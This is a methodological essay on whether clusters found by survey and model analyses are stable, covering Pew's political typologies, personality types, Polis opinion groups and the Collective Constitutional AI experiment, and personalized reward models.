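Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, has published nine typologies of Americans' political values since 1987. The two latest are both titled *Beyond Red vs. Blue*, and each contains nine groups. The 2021 version used 27 questions and a survey of 10,221 adults. The 2026 version, by Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues, used 30 questions and a November 2025 survey of 10,357 adults.

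Both typologies come from weighted k-medoids, which resembles k-means except that the centre of each group is a real respondent, the one with the smallest total distance to the other members. Before clustering, Pew rescaled every question to the same spread so that none would dominate because of its answer scale.

According to the methods appendix of Pew's 2021 report, when respondents skipped questions, Pew filled each gap with a plausible answer ten times, then clustered the ten resulting copies of the data together. In the rare cases where a person with missing answers fell into different groups in different copies, Pew picked one copy at random and published the person's group from that copy. Someone who was a Faith and Flag Conservative in eight copies and a Committed Conservative in two had an 80% chance of the first label.

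In 2021, Pew Research Center reported that k-medoids "consistently returned the same results even with different random starts". The methods appendix of its *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (2026) says the team ran each model several times but does not report how well the runs agreed.

Seed stability addresses only a small part of the uncertainty, because Pew chose its final model from a very large number of candidates. Pew researcher Bradley Jones describes the search in *Behind Pew Research Center's 2021 political typology* (2021). He considered ten algorithms, about 50 possible questions and solutions with six to eleven groups. There are about 470 trillion ways to choose one algorithm and 20 of the 50 questions, even before choosing the number of groups (Jones gives 4.7 trillion, which is too low).

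He first tried to automate the search with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random solutions, keeps the best, alters them slightly and repeats. It scored each solution by how well the groups explained opinions not used in the clustering, such as approval of President Biden. After a weekend and tens of thousands of rounds, it had produced no workable typology, although it had identified questions that contributed little. The team then examined hundreds of solutions by hand.

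The team chose the final grouping based on its statistical quality, how persuasively it described politics, and how well it represented the patterns seen across models. Jones found it reassuring that almost all the models resembled one another, and this resemblance is useful evidence that the broad patterns don't depend on one setting. But the team did not publish a measure of it, such as the average ARI between the final grouping and the alternatives, so readers can't tell how many Americans would have changed groups under another reasonable choice.

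Pew also limited whose answers defined the groups. In 2021 it clustered only registered voters, then assigned everyone else to the most similar group. In 2026 it also left out people who follow government only now and then or hardly at all. Pew explains that less engaged people's answers form less common patterns and that excluding them sharpened the distinctions between groups. One of the 2026 groups, Tuned-Out Middle, is notable for its low interest in politics, but the algorithm defined it without the least interested respondents.

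### Comparing the two typologies

No group kept its name from 2021 to 2026. The table pairs each 2021 group with the 2026 group that seems closest in Pew's descriptions. The 2021 shares come from *Feel you don't fit either political party*, an article by the public radio station WFDD.

| 2021 group | Closest 2026 group | Notable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Left (6%) | Leftward Progressives (7%) | Now the youngest of the nine groups |
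| Establishment Liberals (13%) | Loyal Liberals (11%) | Little apparent change |
| Outsider Left (10%) | Left-Out Left (12%) | Very liberal in 2021, partly moderate in 2026 |
| Democratic Mainstays (16%) | Order and Opportunity Left (18%) | Party loyalists in 2021; a quarter Republican or leaning so in 2026 |
| Stressed Sideliners (15%) | Tuned-Out Middle (9%) | Much smaller |
| Ambivalent Right (12%) | Unconventional Right (12%) | Most wanted Trump to leave politics in 2021; 53% approve of him in 2026 |
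| Committed Conservatives (7%) | Pragmatic and Polite Right (11%) | Loyal Republicans in 2021; 37% Democratic or leaning so in 2026 |
| Faith and Flag Conservatives (10%) | Faith First Conservatives (12%) | Little apparent change |
| Populist Right (11%) | No Apologies Right (9%) | Critical of big corporations in 2021, but not described that way in 2026 |

Groups at the ends of the political spectrum are easier to match across the two surveys than those nearer the middle. Some differences may reflect real change, since Americans elected Donald Trump to a second term between the surveys, but Pew also changed its questions and methods.

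In 2021, the Populist Right combined hard-line views on immigration with the belief that businesses make too much profit, and most of its members wanted higher taxes on household incomes above $400,000. Kiley and colleagues report that economic conservatism united the groups on the right in 2026. Right-wing critics of big business may have become rarer, but none of the 30 questions used in the 2026 clustering covered corporate profits or taxes, so the algorithm had little information to separate these critics from other conservatives.

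The new questions could also have created divisions. Kiley and colleagues find that tone and political style divide the right at least as much as policy does, but an algorithm can only divide people by style if the survey asks about it. The clustering included a question on whether people like it when politicians they agree with humiliate opponents, and another on how important it is to avoid offensive language.

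Other changes affected the distances between respondents. The 2021 clustering included ratings of how warmly people felt towards Republicans and Democrats, which pulled supporters of the same party together, but the 2026 clustering did not. A question about the size of government had follow-ups in 2021 that distinguished modest from drastic change, but only two answers in 2026. For twelve questions with five answers, Pew widened the gaps between the middle answer and those on either side, which increased the distance between people with opposing views.

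An analyst could resolve part of the uncertainty by applying the 2026 method to the 2021 answers, or by assigning the 2026 respondents to the 2021 groups using only the questions that both surveys asked. If the groups changed even when the questions and method stayed the same, a change in the public would be the more likely cause. Pew Research Center said in *About the Political Typology* (2026) that it would release the main data in late 2026. Comparisons with older surveys are harder still because, according to Pew's history of the project, interviewers questioned people face to face in 1987 and by telephone from 1994 to 2017, before the survey moved online.

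Pew presents the 2026 typology as "new and fully revised", not as a replication, and Jones describes typologies as simplifications of a more complex reality. On that view, nine groups can be a good guide to American politics even if no boundary separates them. But the two reports can't show whether the same groups persisted.

Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, avoided the problem by fixing the method in advance. They divided respondents to US election surveys from 1988 to 2024 into two clusters, using 1,000 random starts for each division. They then measured how far apart the clusters were, how much members disagreed within each cluster, and how similar the clusters were in size. The clusters moved apart between 2008 and 2020, which the researchers interpret as growing polarization. This result doesn't require two real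 camps, because the division is only a way to measure polarization, much like comparing the richest and poorest halves of a population.

### Four personality types and one skewed cloud

Personality researchers have tested their types on more people than values researchers have, and have argued about them more openly. Most psychologists describe personality by five traits: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Researchers disagree about whether people also form distinct types. In *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*, Gerlach, Farb and colleagues (2018) analysed four data sets totalling more than 1.5 million participants and reported at least four types.

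The researchers knew that clustering can produce false groups, and found that their four types were a small subset of a much larger number of solutions, most of them spurious. They first fitted a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a sum of bell-shaped clouds in the space of the five traits. They then compared the density of people at the centre of each cloud with a null model that kept the distribution of each trait but made the traits independent. They counted a cloud as a "meaningful cluster" only if the density at its centre was significantly higher than the null model predicted.

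Freudenstein and colleagues (2019) reanalysed one of the four data sets and found that only 42% of the respondents belonged to the four types, according to Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020) in *Commentary: A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*. A typology that leaves out more than half the population can still describe something real, but we can't use it to say what kinds of people there are.

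Katahira and colleagues then showed how the procedure could find types where none exist. They generated artificial people, each with two trait scores, from a single skewed distribution with one peak and a long tail. The best-fitting mixture used seven bell curves to reproduce this shape, and three of them passed the test for meaningful clusters. These three contained 45.5% of the artificial people, close to the 42% in the real data.

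The false clusters appear when the traits are both skewed and related to each other. Skew alone would not be enough, because the null model has the same skewed traits as the data and would reproduce the excess if the traits were independent. Katahira and colleagues argue that real questionnaires can easily meet both conditions. A limited range of answers cuts off one end of a scale and skews the scores, and the calculation that turns answers into trait scores can make the traits depend on one another. They did not measure how much of the original result this explains, so their simulation shows only a possible cause.

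*Reply to Katahira et al.*, by the original researchers Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral, accepted the mechanism and showed that the skewed cloud was extremely hard to tell from a mixture of seven groups. Even with 145,388 artificial people, a test only narrowly distinguished the two (p = 0.012). However, the reply argued that skew did not sufficiently explain the real data.

Gerlach and colleagues base their argument on the number of people in each of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations of above- or below-average scores on five traits. They compared each count with the number expected if the traits had their observed skew but were unrelated. Three of the four types each correspond to one combination, and all three combinations were among the five with the largest excess over the expected number. The fourth type, "Average", is too near the middle to correspond to one.

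This answers the claim that skew alone produced the types, but Katahira and colleagues had claimed that skew and dependence produced them together. An excess in some combinations shows that traits are related, which doesn't require types. Suppose two traits follow ordinary bell curves with a correlation of 0.5. If they were unrelated, 25% of people would be above average on both. With the correlation, the share is

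1/4 + arcsin(0.5)/(2π) = 1/3,

although the population is still a single cloud. A stronger test would compare the data with one skewed cloud whose traits are related in the same way as the real ones.

The two sides may disagree less than the word "types" suggests. Gerlach and colleagues reply that they never claimed everyone belongs to a type. They use the word for regions where people are more concentrated than expected, and they still regard traits as fundamental. In this weaker sense, the four types could be real features of the distribution, but they would not justify sorting a population into four kinds of people.

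### An older scheme with three types

An earlier scheme divided people into three types. Resilient people adapt well and have favourable scores on all five traits, overcontrolled people are inhibited and anxious, and undercontrolled people are impulsive. *The Replicability and Utility of Three Personality Types* (2002) tested the scheme on four groups of adults: 1,856 people in a study of ageing, 486 in a mental health survey, 2,420 university alumni and 274 in a programme to reduce the risk of HIV infection.

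The types clearly replicated in only one of the four samples, and by only one standard of comparison, with a kappa of 0.60 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The paper concludes that the types "are not robust empirical entities". They did predict people's psychological functioning, but the trait scores always predicted it better, which suggests that the types were useful only as shorthand for the traits.

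Kerber, Roth and Herzberg (2021), in *Personality types revisited*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 19 earlier studies. The resilient type appeared in all 19, the undercontrolled type in 17 and the overcontrolled type in 16. Three further types appeared in six, four and two. The total number of types varied from three to five across the studies, so some individual types have been replicated much better than the full sets they belong to.

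The resilient type may succeed in new samples because it is one end of a dimension running from favourable to unfavourable self-descriptions. Kerber and colleagues note that in solutions with only two clusters, the resilient type typically stands opposite a group with the reverse profile. The students studied by Pinto and colleagues divided in much the same way. Any questionnaire that measures such a dimension can yield a "resilient" group at one end.

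For their own analysis, Kerber and colleagues used the answers of 22,820 Germans to a 15-question personality test. They drew 20 random samples, split each in half and clustered both halves with three algorithms. They then checked how well the groups from one half predicted the groups in the other. The table shows the average kappa.

| Algorithm | Three groups | Four groups | Five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
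| K-means, started from a hierarchical clustering | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Latent profile analysis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Spectral clustering | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

An analyst using only k-means would conclude that five types replicate very well, but latent profile analysis, the version of latent class analysis for numerical scores, points to three. The researchers chose the five k-means groups, which also did best on several measures of cluster quality, and concluded that the data have a replicable five-part structure.

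Yet the algorithms did not all group the same people together. With five groups, k-means and spectral clustering put 81% of people in matching groups, but latent profile analysis matched them for only 21% and 23% of people, respectively. About 20% would match by chance if the five groups were of similar size. The high agreement between the halves therefore showed that k-means gives repeatable results on these data, but latent profile analysis, also a reasonable method, divided the same people almost independently.

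### How groups recur without boundaries

A group can replicate in every sample even though no such group exists. For example, suppose a survey measures how strongly people care about an issue, and the scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Most people score near zero, and the number of people falls steadily as the score rises, so the distribution has a single peak at zero and no gaps.

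An analyst asks k-means for two groups. At the best solution, the cut t lies halfway between the averages of the two groups. In this distribution, the average above any cut is t + 1, and the average below it is 1 − t/(eᵗ − 1). The cut must therefore satisfy

t = 2 − t/(eᵗ − 1),

which gives t ≈ 1.59. About 80% of people fall below the cut, with an average score of 0.59, and 20% fall above it, with an average of 2.59. The analyst might report an indifferent majority and a committed minority.

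This is the only solution, so in a large sample almost every seed leads to it. A new sample from the same population will give nearly the same cut, as will a sample from another country where concern has the same distribution. The finding would pass a seed test and a replication, and could then appear in a review as a type found in every study, even though only the skew in the distribution has recurred.

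The skew may come from the questionnaire. If many respondents choose the highest answer, people who feel strongly and people who feel extremely strongly receive the same score, and the scores pile up at one end. Every survey that uses the same questions will have the same pile-up, and a clustering program may identify the people in it as a group. Adding stronger answers to the scale would spread these people out. A group that existed only because of the old scale would then shrink or disappear, while a group of people with distinctive values should remain recognizable.

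The European classes have not been tested this way. Rudnev and colleagues say it is unknown whether the groups in another typology, which Lee and colleagues based on a modified version of Schwartz's questionnaire, would reappear with a different questionnaire. The same is true of Rudnev and colleagues' own five classes, because all three rounds used the same 21 descriptions.

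## Opinion groups on the Polis platform: reported groups recomputed

On Polis, participants write the statements that others vote on, each person sees only some of them, and the software regroups everyone while voting continues. The European Social Survey and Pew instead put the same questions to everyone and clustered the answers after the survey had closed. Governments, political movements and civic groups use Polis, and reports on a consultation often lead with the number of opinion groups. That number can depend on the order in which people voted as well as how they voted.

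### From votes to groups

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Polis*. The software keeps a table with one row per participant and one column per statement, and records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes, then replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. If 60 people agreed, 20 disagreed and 20 passed, everyone who has not voted on the statement gets 0.4.

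These filled-in values can make up most of the table. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations. In 64 of them, new statements kept arriving, and the median participant voted on only 15% of the available statements.

Next, principal component analysis (PCA) finds the two directions along which the rows differ most and uses them as the axes of a map. Missing votes are filled with average values, so people with few votes land near the centre. To correct for this, the software multiplies each person's position by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements therefore ends up twice as far from the centre as before. Small and colleagues call their treatment of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc".

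The map also discards a lot of information. In a 2015 conversation about Uber, part of the Taiwanese consultation process vTaiwan, the two axes captured 22% and 6.2% of the variation in the votes. The clustering ignored the other 72%, some of which was probably noise.

K-means then divides the people on the map into 100 small clusters, mainly to reduce the data needed to update the display. A second round of k-means combines these into two, three, four and five groups, and the software picks the number with the best silhouette score. For one person, let a be the average distance to the other members of their group and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The person's silhouette is

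s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score for a grouping is the average over everyone. It is close to 1 when groups are compact and far apart, and negative when people are typically closer to another group than to their own. For the four respondents at (0,0), (0,1), (4,0) and (4,1), the left/right split scores 0.75 and the top/bottom split −0.36.

The formula needs a second group to compare with, so the selection starts at two and cannot conclude that everyone belongs together.

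### The order of arrival as a starting point

Only the first calculation in a Polis conversation starts from random numbers. Each later update starts from the previous update's axes, cluster centres and group count, which Gelauff calls the warm path. The order in which votes arrive can therefore change the resulting groups, as the random seed can in an ordinary k-means run.

This can change the result for the four respondents. Suppose (0,0) and (0,1) vote first, and the program places one centre on each. When (4,0) and (4,1) arrive, the program stays at the top/bottom split. That split has a silhouette of −0.36, whereas three groups (the two early voters together and each latecomer alone) score 0.38, counting a person alone in a group as 0, as is usual. The program would therefore report three groups. If (0,0) and (4,0) had voted first, it would have found the left/right split, which scores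 0.75, and reported two groups, even though everyone gave the same answers. Real conversations have far more participants, and Polis adds the layer of small clusters, but a centre inherited from early voters can cause the same error.

The developers had practical reasons for this design. Starting from the previous axes saves computation, because a few new votes rarely move them far. Participants can also watch the map while they vote, and The Computational Democracy Project wants them to use the groups to see where they stand relative to others. This would be difficult if the groups kept changing, as they could early on, when people have cast few votes and each new one can shift the map. Small and colleagues therefore added a rule that the display changes the number of groups only after the new number has scored best four times in a row. Continuity with earlier displays matters much less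 in the final report, once voting has closed.

Arrival order affects the votes too. Early participants see later statements only if they return. The software also chooses which statements to show partly by how well they separate people on the current map, so an early map influences which votes come in later. It favours popular statements as well. According to Gelauff, after ten votes a statement everyone agreed with gets 121 times the weight of one everyone disagreed with, if the two are equally far from the centre of the map. Clustering the final votes from scratch removes the warm start but not these effects.

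### What changed when the final votes were clustered afresh

Gelauff searched the web for published Polis data and found usable records of 271 conversations. He concentrated on 119 that had at least 100 voters and a clear voting period. They are not a random sample of Polis conversations, and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of them.

He first tested the random start by drawing six random starting points for the first round of PCA for 180 conversations. The groupings were identical in 97.8% of cases. This is unsurprising because the program finds the main axis by repeatedly multiplying a random direction by a matrix that describes how the votes vary together, and each multiplication strengthens the direction with the most variation relative to the others. In the Uber conversation, each step would shrink the second axis's contribution relative to the first by a factor of 6.2/22, or 0.28. After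 ten steps, about three millionths of it would remain, so the random start would hardly matter.

Gelauff then clustered the final votes without the warm path, keeping the other settings fixed, and compared the number of groups with the number Polis had reported.

| Number of groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Final votes clustered afresh (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 (75%) | 70 (63%) |
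| 3 | 20 (18%) | 15 (13%) |
| 4 | 6 (5%) | 15 (13%) |
| 5 | 3 (3%) | 12 (11%) |

The two numbers matched in 70 of the 112 conversations for which he had both. The fresh clustering gave more groups in 33 and fewer in 9. (It is a coincidence that 70 also appears in the table.)

Many of the 70 matches could be due to chance, because both methods most often produce two groups. Given the frequencies in the table, two unrelated counts would match in about half of the conversations, or 56 of the 112. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.25.

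A matching number of groups also doesn't mean that the same people were grouped together. Gelauff could not reproduce the reported assignments "in any meaningful way". The exported files contain the votes and the final groups, but not the intermediate states or when the software calculated them. A published Polis grouping can therefore pass a test with new seeds even though nobody can reconstruct it from the published data.

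The fresh counts fit the final votes better by the silhouette criterion, but Gelauff does not claim that they are more correct than the reported ones, and a good silhouette doesn't establish that the groups are real. The warm path also may not explain every mismatch. He encountered several bugs in the code, and the conversations took place over more than eight years, so software changes may account for some of the differences.

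The four-in-a-row rule may help explain why the number of groups usually rose. If the best-scoring number alternates between three and four from one update to the next, neither scores best four times in a row, and the display can stay at two. The software also allows fewer groups when it has little to cluster, so conversations tend to begin with two. Gelauff did not test these explanations separately.

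The number of groups can affect what happens after the vote. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes a vTaiwan consultation on AI regulation in which Polis reported five groups among 104 online voters, an average of about 21 per group. The organisers used the groups and the most divisive statements to build a decision tree for a face-to-face workshop with 44 participants. Yang and Bachmann write that Polis uses the silhouette "to ensure stability", but the score measures how well separated the groups are in one solution, not whether another starting point or voting order would also have produced five.

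### Repeating the analysis with Red Dwarf

Researchers who want to try other settings can use Red Dwarf, a Python reimplementation of the Polis calculations. It also computes groups for two related platforms, Agora and Voxit. Polis Community's *API Reference* documents the main settings.

| Step | Polis | Other options in Red Dwarf |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the map | PCA | PaCMAP or LocalMAP, which try to keep similar people close together |
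| Forming groups | K-means | HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and can leave people ungrouped |
| Number of groups | Two to five | A fixed number or a different maximum |
| Starting centres | Centres from the previous update | Centres supplied by the user or taken from the data |
| Votes included | All votes so far | Only votes up to a chosen time |

With the last two options, a researcher can imitate the warm path by clustering the votes up to one moment and passing the resulting centres to the next calculation. The imitation would only be approximate, because the exports do not record when Polis made its updates or when moderators removed statements.

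Unless the user supplies starting centres, Red Dwarf starts k-means without random numbers. The documentation describes the starting centres as the first distinct points in the data, but the code sorts the points before choosing, so the centres all start at one edge of the map. For the four respondents, they would be (0,0) and (0,1), which lead to the poor top/bottom split on every run. A user would find this problem by supplying different starting centres, but not by changing the seed.

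Conveners have little research to help them choose among these options. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) finds that almost no one has studied which algorithms deliberation platforms should use, and considers incomplete votes a fundamental difficulty. Gelauff advises conveners to run their own analysis after a conversation closes.

### Why the groups affect which statements win

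Polis also uses the groups to rank statements by how widely people support them. The measure, called group-informed or group-aware consensus, is meant to stop a majority from overriding a minority. For group g and statement c, the software estimates the probability that a member agrees as

P(g, c) = (1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who vote),

where the added 1 and 2 give a value of ½ when nobody has voted. The consensus score multiplies these estimates over all groups:

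C(c) = P(1, c) × P(2, c) × … × P(G, c).

Strong opposition from any group, however small, lowers the product. But the formula gives every group the same influence, so splitting a group in two can change the ranking.

Suppose group A has 100 members and group B has 200, and everyone votes on two statements. In A, 90 people agree with the first statement and 75 with the second. In B, 140 agree with the first and 160 with the second. A new run then splits B into two groups of 100, each with the same agreement rates as B.

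| Statement | Agreement in A | Agreement in B | Score with two groups | Score with B split in half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 70% | 0.62 | **0.43** |
| Second | 75% | 80% | 0.59 | **0.47** |

With two groups, the first statement wins. After B is split, the second wins, although nobody has changed their vote and the two halves of B hold the same views. This happens because B's opinion now enters the product twice, which favours the statement B prefers.

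Some other measures avoid this effect. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) scores a statement by its approval in the least supportive group. This approval is 70% for the first statement and 75% for the second, both before and after the split, so the second ranks higher either way. The measure still depends on the grouping, because a split that isolates the people who object to a statement lowers that statement's score.

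### The groups behind a language model's principles

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used these scores to select principles for training a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The experiment builds on Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written list of principles called a constitution.

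The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who were already somewhat familiar with generative AI, in a sample representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI chatbot should behave, and moderators kept 275. Participants cast 38,252 votes, which cover at most 14% of the possible pairs of participant and kept statement. Polis's standard method returned two opinion groups.

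The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723. They merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions and trained a model on the result. This model showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution on all nine social dimensions tested, and the two performed about equally well in language and mathematics.

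Huang and colleagues published more about their groups than many Polis users do. They named the clustering method, showed the statements that best distinguished the groups, and released the anonymized votes and the code that produced the constitution. Their figure shows groups of 708 and 386 members, a total of 1,094, which is more than the number of participants. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), an earlier post about the project, explains that the figure uses the raw data, before invalid participants were removed. The paper's main text does not report the silhouette score, the results for other numbers of groups, or whether the two groups reappeared when the researchers clustered the data again.

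Finding two groups is weak evidence of two camps, because Polis would have looked for at least two in any case. The votes suggest broad agreement. Huang and colleagues measured a statement's polarization as 1 minus the gap between the shares of people who agreed and disagreed with it. The median was 0.25, so the two shares were 75 percentage points apart for a typical statement.

Much of the constitution would probably stay the same if participants were grouped differently. With two groups, a product of 0.723 requires an estimated agreement of at least 72.3% in each, so every selected statement was popular with both. However, the cutoff was close to the median score of 0.70, and a different grouping could easily change which statements near the cutoff were selected.

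A different grouping would matter more if one of the two groups contained a smaller, distinct group. Suppose 60 of the 386 people in the second group disagreed with a statement, while everyone else in that group and 90% of the first group agreed with it. The score would be about 0.76, enough for inclusion. If Polis had put those 60 people in their own group, the score would be below 0.02.

Nobody appears to have published a recomputation of these groups, although the data are public. Gelauff cites the project but gives no separate result for it. A researcher could rescore the 275 statements with one, two and three groups and count how many of the selected statements drop out. The result would be useful beyond this experiment because the Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* now offers the same combination of Polis groups and group-aware consensus to any community that wants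 to write a constitution for an AI model.

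## Personalized reward models: seeds, planted differences and held-out tests

Personalized reward models learn from choices between AI responses instead of votes on statements. Grouping people by their weights in these models means little if the weights change with the seed or don't help predict choices held out of training.

### Ten reward models trained on the same data

Even ordinary reward models, which score a response the same way for every user, vary between runs. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained ten of them with the same settings on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs. They compared the models' scores, which range from 1 to 20, on RewardBench, a benchmark that gives an accepted and a rejected response to each prompt.

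| Type of prompt | Variance of the accepted response's score (mean) | Variance of the gap between the two scores (mean) | Variance of the gap (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| Harder chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

On chat prompts, the ten scores for one response had a standard deviation of about 2 points. This overstates the problem, because a model's preference between two responses depends only on the gap between their scores. That gap had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on chat prompts and 0.3 on reasoning prompts.

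Banerjee and colleagues don't report how often the models preferred different responses, and we can't work it out from the variance alone. With a standard deviation of 1.5 on a chat prompt, about a quarter of models would prefer the rejected response if the average gap were 1 point, but almost none would if it were 5 points. The low variance on reasoning prompts doesn't prove that the models agree either. When two responses have nearly the same internal representation, every model gives them nearly the same score, and a tiny difference between models can reverse the order.

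The ten models also shared one frozen copy of the language model Gemma-2B and differed only in their final layers, each with 2,048 weights. Fitting such a layer is a convex problem, so it has no poor local optima, and with enough training the ten layers should agree closely on the gaps. Banerjee and colleagues trained them for only half a pass through the data, so much of the disagreement probably came from starting values that training had not yet erased. The same researchers' *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes the same ten models, so it isn't an independent measurement.

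Because the ten layers share one frozen language model, they also can't show how results vary with the pretraining seed. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues compared sets of reward models that differed only in the seed for fine-tuning with sets that also differed in the seed for pretraining, the much longer stage in which a language model learns from general text. Averaging the scores worked better when the pretraining seeds differed, which suggests that those models made more varied mistakes.

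Errors in a single reward model can determine whether further training helps. In a second experiment, Banerjee and colleagues trained 20 final layers on a small Llama model and used one at a time as the reward for fine-tuning a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. They judged the results with a separate reward model, which they treated as the true reward. With standard training, the fine-tuned model had a 28% chance of ending up worse than the starting model when they kept changes small, and a 64% chance when they allowed the largest changes. A method that gave less weight to rewards on which the other layers disagreed reduced this to 5–7%. The high failure rates reflect weak reward models as well as disagreement between them, since a single layer predicted only 58.6% of held-out human preferences on average.

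### When a model ignores the user

Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning in 2024 to infer a hidden variable, z, for each user. An encoder reads the user's past choices and returns a probability distribution for z, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. A decoder then scores responses, taking z into account. Training maximizes

E[log P(choices | z)] − β × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the user's distribution is from a standard normal distribution, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty discourages the encoder from reading too much into a few choices.

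The penalty also rises when the encoder distinguishes between users. Suppose two equally large camps have opposite preferences and β is 1. An encoder that always tells the camps apart incurs a penalty of at least ln 2, or 0.69, per user. If members of each camp choose the response they prefer 55% of the time, knowing the camp improves the log-likelihood by only 0.005 per comparison, so it takes about 140 comparisons per user to offset the penalty. If they choose it 80% of the time, four comparisons are enough. When the differences are weak or the data are sparse, the best solution can be to give every user the same distribution. The decoder then ignores z and the personalized model becomes an ordinary reward model, a failure called posterior collapse.

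In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that an encoder based on Llama-3.2-3B clearly separated two types of user in a simple data set about pet preferences, but one based on the larger Llama-3.1-8B collapsed. Collapse also occurred with UF-P, a more varied data set in which users differ in how much they value qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Users of two or four known types merged into a single cloud. Besides sparse data, Kim and Kim suspect that noisy feedback makes z unreliable, so the decoder learns to do without it, and that the decoder can already predict many choices from the prompt and responses alone.

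To detect collapse, they gave the encoder an imaginary opposite of each user, made by reversing every choice. In a working model, the mean changed sign, from μ to about −μ, and σ stayed the same. In a collapsed model, neither changed, so the encoder could not tell a user from their opposite.

Kim and Kim's remedy makes this test part of the training by adding a term that penalizes the encoder unless opposite users receive opposite means and similar standard deviations. It also lets z follow a distribution more complex than the normal and adjusts how strongly z affects each prediction. They report less collapse and better predictions of preferences.

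However, the remedy makes a spread of users harder to interpret. The new term rewards the encoder for reacting to a user's choices, whether or not they reflect a lasting preference. Even a user who answered at random would have an opposite, and the encoder would learn to place the two on opposite sides. Clear separation between users is therefore partly a product of the training method, and only predictions of new choices can show whether it is useful.

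Whether a model collapses can also vary from run to run. Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, based a model of people's values on variational preference learning and included a version of the swap penalty. When they searched for good settings, nine of 15 training runs ended with a validation loss between 0.03 and 0.05. The other six ended near 0.5, which they attribute to collapse. The settings changed along with the starting values, so the search doesn't show how often the seed alone causes collapse.

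Xu and colleagues chose 32 dimensions for z because all three runs of that size had succeeded, compared with two of six runs with 16 dimensions and four of six with 64. This is weak evidence for 32, because if every size had the same 60% chance of success, all three runs would still succeed about one time in five.

### Giving the model someone else's profile

Xu and colleagues tested whether their model used personal information by comparing its predictions for each person when it received that person's own profile, no personal information, or the profile of another randomly assigned person. A collapsed model would do equally well in all three conditions.

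They also tested two other kinds of personalized model. PAL describes each person as a mixture of a few prototypes and scores a response by its distance from that person's ideal. LoRe (low-rank reward modelling) gives each person non-negative weights on a few shared rewards. The table shows the percentage of held-out answers that each model predicted correctly.

| Data | Model | Own profile | No personal information | Someone else's profile |
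|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | VISTA | 78.9 | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| World Values Survey | PAL | 78.0 | 72.8 | 71.4 |
| World Values Survey | LoRe | 75.9 | 70.2 | 69.6 |
| PrimeX | VISTA | 63.2 | 61.5 | 61.2 |
| PrimeX | PAL | 63.1 | 61.5 | 61.1 |
| PrimeX | LoRe | 62.5 | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| Food2D | VISTA | 62.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Food2D | PAL | 60.0 | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| Food2D | LoRe | 59.1 | 49.7 | 50.7 |

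The World Values Survey results come from 848 American and British respondents who were not in the training data. For PrimeX, the models used 18 answers about general beliefs, such as whether the world is safe, to predict 858 Americans' answers to other questions. Food2D simulates people with known tastes, but their choices are so noisy that even perfect knowledge of those tastes would give only 66% accuracy.

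Every model did better with a person's own profile on all three data sets, so the profiles contained personal information. On the World Values Survey, VISTA's accuracy was 8.7 points higher with the right profile than with someone else's, a comparison that tests whether the model uses the profile. Its accuracy was only 6.2 points higher than with no personal information, which measures how much personalization helps. The two figures differ by 2.5 points because VISTA did worse with a wrong profile than with none.

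Much of the benefit disappeared when Xu and colleagues used the profiles to steer a chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On the World Values Survey, the steered model correctly predicted 64.9% of answers with a person's own profile and 63.3% with the average profile. Both figures are well below the 72.7% that the original value model achieved with no personal information.

The profiles also didn't divide people into types. Xu and colleagues identified the main direction in which the profiles steered the chat model, which ran roughly from secular to religious and traditional views. When they plotted respondents by their answers and coloured them by their position on this axis, they saw a smooth gradient with no clusters. The steered model's placement of unseen respondents had a correlation of 0.73 with their actual position. Individual differences in values can therefore be real and predictable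 even when the population contains no distinct groups.

### Separating shared and personal preferences

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, reached a much less favourable result with choices between chatbot responses. Their model resembles LoRe, but it splits each user's weights into a shared and a personal part:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u.

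Everyone has the same w̄, and δ_u is specific to user u. With e for a response's features and V for the shared rewards, as in the low-rank model, the user's reward for the response is

r_u = eᵀV(w̄ + δ_u) = eᵀVw̄ + eᵀVδ_u.

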